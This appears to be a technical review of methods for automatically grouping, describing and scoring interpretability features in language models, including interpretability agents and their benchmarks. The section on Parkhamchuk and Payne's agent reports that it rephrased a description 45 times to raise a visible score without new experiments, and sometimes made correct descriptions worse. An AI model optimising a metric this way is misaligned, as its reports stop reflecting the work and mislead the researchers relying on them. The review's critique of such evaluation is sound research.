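An attribution graph shows the features active on one prompt and their estimated effects on each other and on the output. These graphs are large. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2025) removed the least influential features from Gemma 2 2B's graph for the prompt "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" and still had 1,182 left.

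Researchers make the graphs readable by merging features that seem to do the same job into a "supernode". *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes software built for doing this by hand. A person clicks on a node, reads its top-activating examples, pins it if it seems important, and groups it with others like it. A finished graph for the Dallas prompt might have supernodes called "Dallas", "Texas" and "say Austin". The features in "say Austin" make the model more likely to output "Austin". Annotating one graph can take a researcher one to two hours.

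#### Reading the descriptions

The simplest way to automate grouping is to have a language model do it. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, used GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model. The model describes each feature, proposes groups for the 50 most influential ones, assigns the rest in batches, and then merges or drops groups. This costs about five cents for a graph of 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one of about 585.

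Patel and colleagues compared the results with 15 graphs that people had annotated. In one test, a language model read a description of a group and had to pick the feature that belonged to it from a list of ten. It was right 67% of the time for the human groups and 93% for the automatic ones.

This probably overstates the advantage of the automatic groups. The test matches descriptions to descriptions, and GPT-5 mini had formed its groups by reading descriptions. The nine wrong answers were features that nobody had put in any group, but the human annotators grouped only about 34 features per graph, so some of the "wrong" features may have fitted the group. When Patel and colleagues limited GPT-5 mini to the top 50 features, its score fell to 81%. In a second test, where the judge had to pick out passages that activate a group's features, the human groups scored 82% and the automatic ones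 83%.

They also tried 100 prompts like the Dallas one, where the model has to work out the state or country before it can name the capital. In 97 of them, the method found a supernode for this intermediate step. Suppressing the supernode made the right answer less likely and amplifying it made that answer more likely, so the groups played a causal role as well as having plausible names. The method did less well on arithmetic, where its labels were too coarse to capture structure researchers already knew about.

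GPT-5 mini's instructions restrict what it can find. They tell it not to create groups for grammatical or structural patterns "under any circumstances". For capitals, this removes clutter. But one of the 15 test prompts is "The keys on the cabinet", where the model has to continue with "are" rather than "is". Hanna and colleagues illustrate the graph for this prompt with a feature that seems to activate at the end of plural subjects, which is just the sort of feature that the rule excludes. (Another part of the instructions makes an exception for prompts about grammar, so the result may depend on which instruction GPT-5 mini follows.)

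#### Comparing causes and effects

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons without using descriptions. For each neuron, they calculate how much each word of the prompt contributed to its activation, and how much the neuron raises or lowers the score of each likely output. Let A be the cosine similarity between two neurons' inputs and C the similarity between their effects, with negative values counted as zero. Their overall similarity is

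S = 2AC / (A + C)

Two neurons that respond to the same words (A = 0.9) but have almost unrelated effects (C = 0.1) have S = 0.18, while a simple average would give 0.5. If their effects are opposite, S is zero. A clustering algorithm then divides the neurons into a number of groups that the researchers set by hand.

On the capitals task with 64 groups, this method had a silhouette score of 0.19. A variant scored 0.27, but its groups were much more uneven in size, and in 5.2% of the pairs within a group the two neurons had opposite effects on every output. Arora and colleagues chose the lower-scoring method, which had almost no such pairs. That seems right, because neurons that cancel each other out should not count as doing the same job.

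They then tested the groups by switching them off in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The model normally completes the Dallas prompt with "Austin" 96.5% of the time. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced this to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%.

The results were more mixed for a prompt that gets the model to give harmful medical advice. Without intervention, 28% of its answers were harmful. Switching off the group labeled "pills safety redirect" raised this to 88%, as the label suggests, though more of the answers were also incoherent. But switching off "medication safety deflection" reduced it to 0%, the opposite of what its label suggests. That group clearly affects how often the answers are harmful, but its label is probably wrong.

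#### Testing features on new prompts

Birardi and Paulo have a language model write a few variations on the original prompt, then group features by how they respond to them. One feature in the Dallas graph is active on the word "is" and could easily be mistaken for a feature about that word. On the new prompts it is active on "is", "the" and "as", always just before the word "capital", so fixed rules assign it to the supernode "Say (capital)". A researcher who disagrees can look up and change the threshold that produced the assignment.

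To test the groups, they suppressed the supernodes for one answer, amplified those for another, and checked whether the model switched. For example, they tried to make it name the capital of Texas when the prompt was about a city in Ohio. As controls, they did the same with random features and with the most influential features in the graph, regardless of group. They tuned the strength of the intervention in all three cases. The model switched to the intended answer in the following share of pairs:

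| Task | Supernodes | Random features | Most influential features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of US states | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

Birardi and Paulo developed the method on the capitals task and applied it unchanged to the others, so its success with books is encouraging, though it was only modestly successful with painters.

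They could compare their supernodes with human ones only for Dallas. For each of the other 49 states, they tried to switch the answer from that state's capital to "Austin", and succeeded 40 times with their own supernodes for Texas and 38 times with the human ones. Yet the human annotators had put 21 features into five supernodes, while the program had put 458 into eight. An intervention like this can show that a supernode contains enough of the features that matter, but it is much less informative about whether some of the others belong elsewhere, or whether "Texas" should have been two supernodes.

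## Writing and scoring descriptions automatically

Several of the grouping methods above start from descriptions that a language model wrote, so mistakes in the descriptions carry over into the groups. The researcher with the "overdue" feature found her mistakes by writing new sentences and looking at the activations, but a program that describes hundreds of thousands of components needs a check that produces a number.

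The largest early attempt was OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, in which Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to write and score a description for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. Kopf and colleagues compared this method, which they called GPT-Explain, with PRISM.

### Explain, simulate, score

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out the procedure for one neuron:

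1. Explain: run GPT-2 XL over 50,000 texts, take the 20 that activate the neuron most strongly, and show GPT-4 their tokens and activations. GPT-4 writes a short description.
2. Simulate: give the description, but not the activations, to a second copy of GPT-4. It predicts the neuron's activation on every token of some test texts.
3. Score: calculate the correlation between the predicted and the real activations.

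If aᵢ is the real activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated one, and ā and s̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

Suppose that a neuron responds to lateness, and that two descriptions of it lead to these predictions:

| | rent | is | two | months | overdue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Simulated from "things that are late" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
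| Simulated from "money" | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The description about lateness scores 0.99 and the one about money scores 0.11. Multiplying all the predictions by ten would not change either score, so the simulator has to get the pattern right but not the scale.

Bills and colleagues also used a more demanding test, replacing GPT-2 XL's real activations with the simulated ones and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. This took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also checked that people preferred the descriptions with higher scores, in case GPT-4's descriptions contained information that its copy could use but people couldn't understand.

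Most of the scores were low. OpenAI found over 1,000 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8, but considered most of those neurons uninteresting. GPT-4 was worse than people at both writing descriptions and simulating neurons. Scores rose slowly with larger explainers, but fell sharply when the model under study was larger.

Part of the problem was that neurons are hard to describe. The average neuron in layer 10 scored 0.147. When Bills and colleagues searched the same layer for directions that were easy to describe, adjusting each direction to fit its own description, the directions averaged 0.718. The comparison is not entirely fair because they optimised the directions for this score, but the result fits the idea that concepts correspond to directions more often than to single neurons.

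Researchers have since replaced most parts of this method. They now usually describe sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, and these descriptions score much better. Cheap open models can write the descriptions, and simpler tests have largely replaced simulation.

### Precision and recall

A description amounts to a prediction about which texts activate a component, and it can be wrong in two ways. It may fit texts on which the component is inactive, or fail to fit texts on which it is active. Researchers measure these errors separately:

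precision = active texts that fit the description / all texts that fit the description

recall = active texts that fit the description / all active texts

A July 2024 post by EleutherAI, the research group behind Paulo and colleagues' software, gives the example of a feature that is active on the word "stop", but only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" has perfect recall but poor precision, because it also covers the "stop" in "bus stop". The description "'stop' after 'don't'" has perfect precision but misses every "won't stop".

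Simulation scores are much better at detecting low recall than low precision. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show why with a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is described as "the years 2000 and 2001". Bills and colleagues scored each description on ten texts, five with top activations and five drawn at random. The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in one of the random texts. If one text in a thousand contains it, the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The description will almost always get a perfect score, even though it is wrong about one of the two years it names.

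Huang and colleagues then audited 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons that had scored at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put them into sentences. To measure recall, they collected sentences on which the neuron was active and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the description. Precision averaged 0.64 and recall averaged 0.50. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active on a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not on one about Thursday.

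This was a strict test because any activation above zero counted as active. But these were the best-scoring 0.6% of GPT-4's descriptions, and they still missed half of the cases.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues replaced simulation with the yes-or-no questions used for the earlier table of selection rules. In one test, which they call detection, the scorer judges whole passages, five at a time. In the other, called fuzzing, the scorer judges whether the right tokens are highlighted.

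Fuzzing and detection catch different mistakes. A scorer given only the description "the word 'stop'" can often identify whether the right word is highlighted, so the description may do well on fuzzing. It should do worse on detection if the inactive passages mention bus stops.

To compare the tests with human judgement, Paulo and colleagues had people rate, on a four-point scale, how well 81 descriptions fit about 700 passages they were meant to explain. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation, 0.59 for detection, and 0.32 for the test that compares a description with each passage by text similarity. So the simpler fuzzing and detection tests agree with people about as well as simulation does. However, the raters judged whether a description fit a given passage, so their ratings probably tell us little about whether it also fits passages that it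 shouldn't.

Fuzzing may have the same weakness. In its 2024 post, EleutherAI reported that the scorer "utterly fails" to recognise passages with the wrong words highlighted, even though the program had picked those words at random.

Paulo and colleagues also found that descriptions by Llama 3.1 70B, an open model, scored about as well as a person's. This may be progress since 2023, when GPT-4 did worse than people, but the human baseline in EleutherAI's post was one researcher who described 35 features. EleutherAI points out that people don't necessarily write descriptions to do well on these tests.

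### Scoring the formal-endings feature

A good test can still give a misleading score if its passages are unrepresentative. The invented feature for formal endings was active on 10,000 of 1,000,000 passages, and its 300 strongest passages were all about the termination of contracts. Suppose a scorer using the description "termination of contracts" correctly marks all 300 contract passages as active, misses the other 9,700 active passages, and wrongly marks 1% of the inactive passages as active, perhaps because they mention a contract about to expire.

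Detection tests usually report balanced accuracy:

specificity = inactive passages that the scorer rejects / all inactive passages

balanced accuracy = (recall + specificity) / 2

The result depends on which active passages are in the test:

| Active passages in the test | Recall | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the top examples | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.995 |
| All active passages | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.51 |

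The same description looks almost perfect in one test and barely better than guessing in the other.

Balanced accuracy can also hide low precision. The scorer wrongly accepts 1% of the 990,000 inactive passages, or 9,900 passages, and correctly accepts only the 300 about contracts, so its precision on the whole corpus is about 3%. Even the correct description, "formal endings", would have a precision of only about 50% if the scorer recognised all 10,000 active passages and made the same number of mistakes on inactive ones. A test with equal numbers of active and inactive passages won't reveal this low precision, which matters to anyone using the description to predict where a rare feature is active.

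### The cost of labelling

The most direct way to avoid these sampling problems is to have people label everything. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) estimates that, for a model that processes images, paying three people to label each of 50,000 images for one neuron and one description costs about $600, and covering a few thousand neurons can cost $1 million. People also make mistakes, and for rare concepts even a small error rate can change the score considerably.

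Paulo and colleagues estimated the cost of automatic scoring, at 2024 prices, for 100,000 features with 100 passages each:

| Test | Llama 70B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | $588 | $5,500 |
| Fuzzing | $676 | $6,200 |
| Simulation, all tokens at once | $3,600 | $31,500 |
| Simulation, one token at a time | $18,700 | $219,100 |

The cheaper form of simulation needs token probabilities that the companies behind the leading closed models don't provide. Writing descriptions for a million features costs about $200, much less than any of these tests. Checking them by detection would cost nearly 30 times as much, so researchers have an incentive to publish many descriptions and test only a few.

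Detection with Llama costs about as much for 100,000 features as human labelling does for one neuron, mostly because it uses far fewer judgements. It collects 100 per feature, while human labelling collects 150,000 per neuron, a factor of 1,500. The model is also roughly 70 times cheaper per judgement, at about 0.006 cents ($588 for 10 million) compared with about 0.4 cents for a person ($600 for 150,000). At that human rate, judging 100 passages would cost 40 cents. Reading a passage takes longer than looking at an image, so the true price would be higher, but having people check a few hundred important features is well within a normal research budget.

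### Describing a feature by its output

All these tests concern which inputs activate a feature. Some features are easier to describe by their effect on the model's output. Paulo and colleagues mention one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words related to reputation. The inputs that activate it have no simple description, and its detection score is only 0.6.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, propose two ways to find the words that such a feature promotes. The simpler one, VocabProj, needs only the feature's direction v and the matrix W that the model itself uses to turn its final activations into a score for every token:

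scores = W × LayerNorm(v)

VocabProj scores tokens by how directly a feature promotes them, after applying LayerNorm, the model's usual rescaling step. The explainer writes a description from the 50 highest-scoring tokens, which the feature most directly promotes, and the 50 lowest, which it suppresses. The other method, TokenChange, sets the feature to a high activation on 32 random prompts and records which tokens' scores change most. It also captures effects that pass through later layers, which VocabProj ignores.

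Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested each description in two ways. For the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that fit the description and five neutral ones, and the description passed if the feature was more active on the fitting sentences. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model containing it generated text, did the same for two random features, and asked a judge which of the three sets of texts matched the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

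Descriptions based on top-activating examples generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on output tokens did better on the output test, often by a wide margin. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. One exception was a set of descriptions from Transluce, a research lab, which scored highest on the input test. Transluce had written several candidates per neuron and kept the one with the best simulation score, which presumably selected for performance on that test.

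One feature shows why the combination helps. It is active mostly on text about business and competition, and it promotes words about war. Together, these facts suggest a feature for expressions such as "trade war" and "bidding war", though neither fact is very informative alone.

Output tokens can also help find inputs that activate features that seem dead. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that a public database listed as dead and wrote prompts using the tokens that each one promotes or suppresses. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the model's main stream of activations, but only 9% of those in its MLP layers. In most successful cases, a single token after the start-of-text marker was enough. Many of these features had apparently been inactive only because the corpus lacked the right text.

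These methods can usefully describe only features that affect words. A feature that tracks a token's position in the text will probably produce a meaningless list.

### Reading a description from the weights

Golimblevskaia and colleagues, whose clustering method appeared in the previous section, also developed a way to describe transcoder features without an explainer or a corpus. They call it WeightLens. Each transcoder feature has an input direction, which determines what activates it, and an output direction, which it adds to the model's activations. WeightLens uses them in three steps:

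1. Compare the feature's input direction with the model's internal representation of every token, and keep the tokens that match unusually well. Optionally, find the tokens that its output direction promotes, as in VocabProj.
2. Multiply the output directions of features in earlier layers by this feature's input direction. A very large product means that the earlier feature strongly activates this one, so add the tokens from its description to the list.
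3. Run the model on each candidate token and keep only those that activate the feature.

The description consists of the remaining tokens, with different forms of the same word merged. The third step matters because many strong connections in the weights have no effect on real text.

This method worked for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. It fails for features that depend on context, because no single token activates them reliably. Conventional descriptions of those features also tend to score badly.

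On Gemma, texts that matched WeightLens descriptions activated the features at least as reliably as texts that matched conventional descriptions. But the features were more often active on texts that the WeightLens descriptions did not cover. The descriptions therefore had good precision but worse recall, which makes sense for a method that can only list tokens. They could still be useful as a check on an explainer, because they don't share its biases or its choice of examples. However, Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a language model to score them, so the evaluation still depends on one.

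### Features that miss part of their concept

So far, precision and recall have measured how well a description predicts when a feature is active. Someone who wants to use a feature as an alarm for harmful requests needs to know the share of harmful requests on which it is active. This share is the precision of the description "harmful requests" as a predictor of the feature, and the recall of the feature as a detector of harmful requests.

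Tian and colleagues call it sensitivity. To measure it, they had a language model write new texts like a feature's real examples and counted how many activated the feature. They left descriptions out of the prompt so that they would not mistake a wrong description for an unreliable feature. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too vague.

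Sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew. For Gemma 2 2B, it averaged 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 in dictionaries of a million. The same trend appeared in smaller dictionaries for two models and seven designs of sparse autoencoder, including one meant to prevent the problems of large dictionaries. Tian and colleagues had to exclude far more features from the largest dictionaries (79%, compared with 51%), but the trend remained when they compared features that were active equally often.

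Paulo and colleagues found that larger dictionaries get better description scores. A researcher who chooses a dictionary by those scores may therefore get features that are easier to describe but more often fail to activate on texts that match their apparent meaning.

One cause of low sensitivity is feature absorption, which Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues discovered by studying spelling (*A is for Absorption*, 2024). They found a feature in Gemma 2 2B that is active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the model can spell "short". A separate feature for that word is active instead.

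The cause is the same penalty that makes features split. Let u and v be perpendicular directions of length 1, where u stands for "begins with S" and v for "short". The model's activations are u on most S-words and u + v on "short". A person would want one feature for u and one for v. With those, both features are active on "short", and the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2. But the autoencoder can point the second feature along u + v, so that it absorbs the information about the first letter and the first feature stays inactive on this word. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to √2, about 1.41.

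Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in an artificial dataset whose features they had chosen. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the autoencoder's unit for the general feature became inactive whenever the specific feature was present.

They also tested whether Gemma uses the absorbed information. Switching off the "short" feature greatly reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short". After they removed the S direction from that feature, switching it off had little effect.

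Top-activating examples cannot reveal absorption, because every example of the S feature contains a word that begins with S. Someone has to think of testing "short" and notice that the feature is inactive on it. Spelling is unusually easy to check, since a program can list all the words that begin with S. For a concept such as deception, people would first have to label examples.

Chanin and colleagues tested hundreds of dictionaries for language models and found absorption in every one, more often in larger and sparser dictionaries. Their estimates are probably too low, because they counted only cases where the main feature was completely inactive and a single other feature had clearly taken its place.

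### What a high score establishes

If a description gets a high detection score on passages from across the feature's activation range, a language model given only that description can distinguish most of the feature's active passages from random inactive ones. Such a description is enough for browsing a dictionary of features or deciding which ones to study more closely.

A high score is not evidence that the model uses the feature as its description suggests. Huang and colleagues tested this for GPT-4's high-scoring descriptions with prompts such as "The year after 2023 is". They used activation patching to replace the activation of a neuron that supposedly represented years with its activation on a prompt about a different year. If the model relied on that neuron to identify the year, its answer should have changed accordingly. They found no evidence that the neurons had such effects.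 This doesn't prove that the neurons play no role, since many neurons might carry the information together. But editing one of these neurons based on its description would probably not have the expected effect.

Sparse autoencoder features have stronger effects, but a description that predicts a feature's activations well may not predict those effects. Paulo and colleagues amplified features and measured how well a separate description of each feature's effects matched the text the model then wrote. They found a slight negative correlation between this match and the feature's fuzzing score. Someone who wants to steer a model should therefore use an output test, and someone who wants to use a feature as a detector should measure it on labelled examples of what it is supposed to detect.

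Low scores are also hard to interpret. The feature may be meaningless, or it may mainly affect the output, like the one for reputation. The scorer can also be wrong. Tian and colleagues read the examples for features with high sensitivity but low description scores, and most of those features seemed interpretable.

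## Agents that run their own tests on single features

Every explainer described so far works from examples that a program chose in advance. If two descriptions fit those examples equally well, the explainer cannot test which is right. The researcher with the "overdue" feature could find out by testing her own sentences. An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses and runs its own experiments on another model, then revises its hypotheses.

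*SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small open model. A one-shot explanation described a feature as "English negative contractions using 'n't'". The SAGE agent tested "won't" and "don't", found the feature inactive on both, and narrowed the description to "can't". Reading more sentences that contain "can't" would not have revealed the mistake.

### The loop

Most of these agents follow roughly the same steps:

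1. Gather evidence, such as top-activating examples, weaker examples and the tokens that the feature promotes.
2. State several rival hypotheses about the feature.
3. Write test prompts for each hypothesis.
4. Run the model on the prompts and read the activations.
5. Keep, revise or reject each hypothesis.
6. Stop when a hypothesis has held up well enough or the budget runs out.

An agent can complete all six steps without discovering that its description is wrong. Suppose it studies the invented feature for formal endings and starts from "termination of contracts", which is too narrow. If it writes ten sentences about terminated contracts, all ten will activate the feature, and the agent will keep the description. Testing a recipe won't help either, because the feature will be inactive, as the description predicts. To find the error, the agent has to think of a text that doesn't fit the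 description but might still activate the feature, such as one about an annulled marriage. If the description is too broad, like "endings", the agent needs a text that fits it but might not activate the feature, such as one about a couple breaking up.

Shaham and colleagues presented an early agent of this kind, MAIA, in 2024. MAIA is a vision-language model with tools for finding, generating and editing images. It designs a series of experiments on an image model to work out what a neuron responds to or where the model fails.

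Han and colleagues' agent, SAGE, tests its own explanations of sparse autoencoder features and related features in language models. It uses GPT-5 for every role. It starts with ten top-activating examples and four hypotheses about the feature, then writes texts to test each hypothesis. Han and colleagues compared SAGE with one-shot descriptions, also by GPT-5, on ten features from each of four layers in three models. They had a language model write sentences from each description and measured the share that reached at least half of the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over the twelve layers, this share was 0.30 for the one-shot descriptions and 0.59 for SAGE. The correlation between simulated and real activations on held-out examples rose only from 0.64 to 0.71.

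The large gain is on a test that closely resembles SAGE's own practice of writing texts from its hypotheses and checking whether they activate the feature, so the smaller gain is better evidence that the descriptions improved. In its main loop, SAGE mostly writes texts that should activate the feature, so it is good at catching descriptions that are too broad. It leaves many of the tests for overly narrow descriptions to a final review. Starting with 15 hypotheses instead of 5 made little difference, raising the correlation from 0.648 to 0.667.

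### InterpAgent's explanations

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Arnau Marin-Llobet and Javier Ferrando, May 2026) presents InterpAgent, a system with one part that explains features and another that finds them, mostly in Gemma 2 models.

To test a hypothesis, the explaining part writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then scores the hypothesis on seven metrics:

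- detection, as in the previous section, but with only five active and five inactive examples
- a version of fuzzing
- how much better the description fits active examples than inactive ones, according to a language model's ratings
- the same comparison using text similarity
- a language model's overall rating of the description
- the p-value for the difference in activation between the two sets of prompts
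- the size of that difference, d = (mean activation on predicted positives − mean activation on controls) / pooled standard deviation

The agent ranks its hypotheses on each of seven metrics and averages the ranks. It looks at where the best hypothesis is weak, writes new hypotheses and ranks them again. It stops after a fixed number of rounds, or earlier if the same hypothesis keeps ranking first, the average rank barely improves and new controls reveal no more counterexamples. If two hypotheses with different meanings perform about equally well, it reports both and flags the feature as polysemantic.

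The matched controls mean that a hypothesis can fail. For one feature, the one-shot description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. Prompts that fit it activated the feature no more than the controls did (d = 0). Prompts that fit the agent's best revision, which added that the text is informal French, activated the feature more than the controls did (d = 2.53).

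Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured the overall gain by counting how often a refined description ranked above the one-shot description from the same model:

| Model writing the descriptions | Features | One-shot ranked first | A refined one ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 1,600 | 36.6% | 63.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 300 | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60 | 16.7% | 83.3% |

Each one-shot description competed with up to four refined ones. If all five were equally good, a refined one would come first 80% of the time by chance. Claude's refined descriptions won for 50 of the 60 features, compared with 48 expected by chance. GPT-4o mini's won less than 80% of the time, which suggests that its revisions were usually worse than its first attempt. The share expected by chance would be lower if many runs stopped early, so refinement may still help, but these win rates don't establish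 that it does.

The rankings also seem noisy. Two revisions for the French feature are almost identical, both mentioning informal French syntax, colloquial language and discussions of technology. One had d = 1.39 and the other had d = −0.72, so its predicted positives activated the feature less than its controls. The only obvious reason for the difference is that the agent had written different test prompts. The revision with the negative result still ranked above the one-shot description, because the test on new prompts determines only two of the seven ranks.

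InterpAgent's fuzzing metric is questionable too. The program highlights one or two random tokens in an active example and asks a language model whether they caused the activation. A "yes" raises the score, even though the right answer for random tokens will often be "no".

With GPT-4o mini, InterpAgent needs 13 calls per feature instead of one and costs 0.6 cents, about 34 times as much as a one-shot description. It would be fairer to compare InterpAgent's final description with the best of 34 one-shot descriptions, which would cost about the same in total, and to test both on new prompts.

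### InterpAgent's search for features

InterpAgent can also start from a concept when nobody knows which feature to study:

1. Collect prompts in labelled groups, such as 500 in each of several languages, and record every feature's activation on each prompt.
2. Rescale the activations and compress each prompt's long list of them to at most 200 numbers.
3. Link each prompt to its 15 nearest neighbours, and divide the resulting graph into clusters of closely linked prompts.
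4. Test which features are more active in one group than in the others, correct for the number of tests, and drop small differences.
5. Have a language model discard features that look irrelevant or unspecific.

The last step does much of the selecting. For Romance languages, the statistics left 2,453 candidates and the language model kept 18.

The graph's contribution is less clear. With 20 languages, its clusters matched the real languages better than k-means clusters did, scoring 0.315 against 0.118 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another test, with 17 languages and 200 prompts per language, the same settings produced 271 clusters and scored 0.024. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando attribute the drop to the smaller dataset. Since the prompts come with labels, step 4 could compare the labelled groups directly, without clustering.

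The most convincing test used a small model trained on Python code with most of its weights set to zero, which makes individual neurons easier to interpret. Other researchers had spent about a day analysing the model by hand and found four neurons involved in closing quotation marks. InterpAgent found two of the four in under two minutes. Its search could only find neurons that distinguish between groups of prompts chosen by a person. Those groups separated single from double quotation marks, and one of the neurons it missed responds to both.

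### Tools for the failures of one-shot descriptions

Parkhamchuk and Payne designed their agent around the 19 descriptions they had rejected. It runs on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and has tools for each kind of failure:

| Failure | Descriptions (of 50) | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | Tests on new sentences, examples from the whole activation range, similar inactive passages |
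| Misses that the feature is about the output | 7 | List of promoted tokens, steering |
| Factually wrong | 2 | Scoring during the investigation, repeated revision |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | Notes that the agent saves and rereads before its final answer |

Steering here means amplifying or suppressing the feature while the model generates text. The tool for testing new sentences was the most useful. It can generate sentences that should activate the feature, sentences that should not, pairs that differ only in the supposed cause, and edge cases meant to disprove the hypothesis. For example, the agent used sentences about music videos to show that a feature for recorded evidence does not simply respond to the word "video".

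So this agent had the means to refute its hypotheses, and sometimes it did. For one feature, Paulo and colleagues' software had given the preposition "on" as the cause, while the agent correctly identified nouns related to television. But it scored no better overall on the 27 features that Parkhamchuk and Payne compared:

| Descriptions by | Detection | Fuzzing | Text similarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
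| Paulo and colleagues' software | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The agent cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, so describing the whole dictionary of about 16,000 features would cost roughly $6,000 to $27,000.

One reason for the disappointing result is that the agent could see its score. In one investigation, it tested four theories in five rounds, then rephrased its description 45 times to gain 2%, without running another experiment. It rarely used steering, because learning about a feature's output does not improve detection or fuzzing scores. It also sometimes revised the right description into a worse one. More attempts helped more than better evidence on these metrics, since a simple script that tried several ways of writing a description and kept the highest-scoring result beat both the agent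 and the standard software.

Parkhamchuk and Payne wondered whether the features limit the scores, since a feature that mixes several patterns has no clean description. They take the experts' low scores as weak evidence for this. But one of their examples suggests that the problem lies in the scorer. The description "The phrase 'so far'" scored 97.5% on detection, while an expert's description that covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" scored 59%. A competent scorer should have recognised nearly all the same passages from the expert's description. Since the shorter description scored so well, the feature clearly allows a high score, and the scorer apparently handled the more detailed description badly. An agent that optimises such a score will learn to leave out true details.

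### Finding the feature for a given concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tests agents without letting them see their scores. In each of 20 tasks, the agent receives a concept, such as "Portuguese", "cat" or "clinical symptom reports", and has to find the best feature for it among 131,072 in one layer of Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes its own texts and submits up to 64 at a time to a tool, which either returns the most active features or measures candidates that the agent names. The agent can make unlimited requests within an hour, and then submits one feature.

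The benchmark has no ground truth in the strict sense. For each task, it has an "Expert" feature, which Tan and colleagues took from a public database's settings for steering or chose by testing candidates on example texts. They then score the agent's feature in three ways:

- Rank = 100 × 2r_E / (r + r_E), where r is the feature's average position when all features are sorted by their activation on texts about the concept, and r_E is the Expert's.
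- Activation = 100 × max(0, 2p − 1), where p is the chance that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does. Many of the controls are near misses, such as English sentences about Portuguese.
- Steering measures how much more of the concept appears in the model's answers when the feature is amplified, compared with normal answers or a random direction, whichever has more. GPT-4o judges the answers.

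The overall score is the average of the three, and each agent attempted every task three times:

| Agent | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert features | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.3 | 90.9 | 26.6 | 62.6 |
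| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 69.5 | 86.8 | 22.4 | 59.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.6 | 84.2 | 23.2 | 54.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.7 | 84.9 | 24.3 | 52.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The top three are too close to separate, since their overall scores vary by up to about two points between runs.

The Expert features have two advantages in this comparison. Tan and colleagues checked most of these features using the evaluation texts, so the Expert's 98.9 for Activation isn't an independent result. Rank also gives a feature a lower score if it is less active than the Expert feature, even if it is otherwise as good. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol found a Portuguese feature that separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the Expert feature (88.8 against 85.0), but its average position was 643, compared with 13 for the Expert feature, so its Rank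 score was only 4.

Tan and colleagues conclude that agents are much worse at finding features that affect the output than at finding features that respond to the right texts. However, the agents' only tool measured activations, so they could not test steering before they submitted. Their scores may be low mostly because activations are a poor guide to steering.

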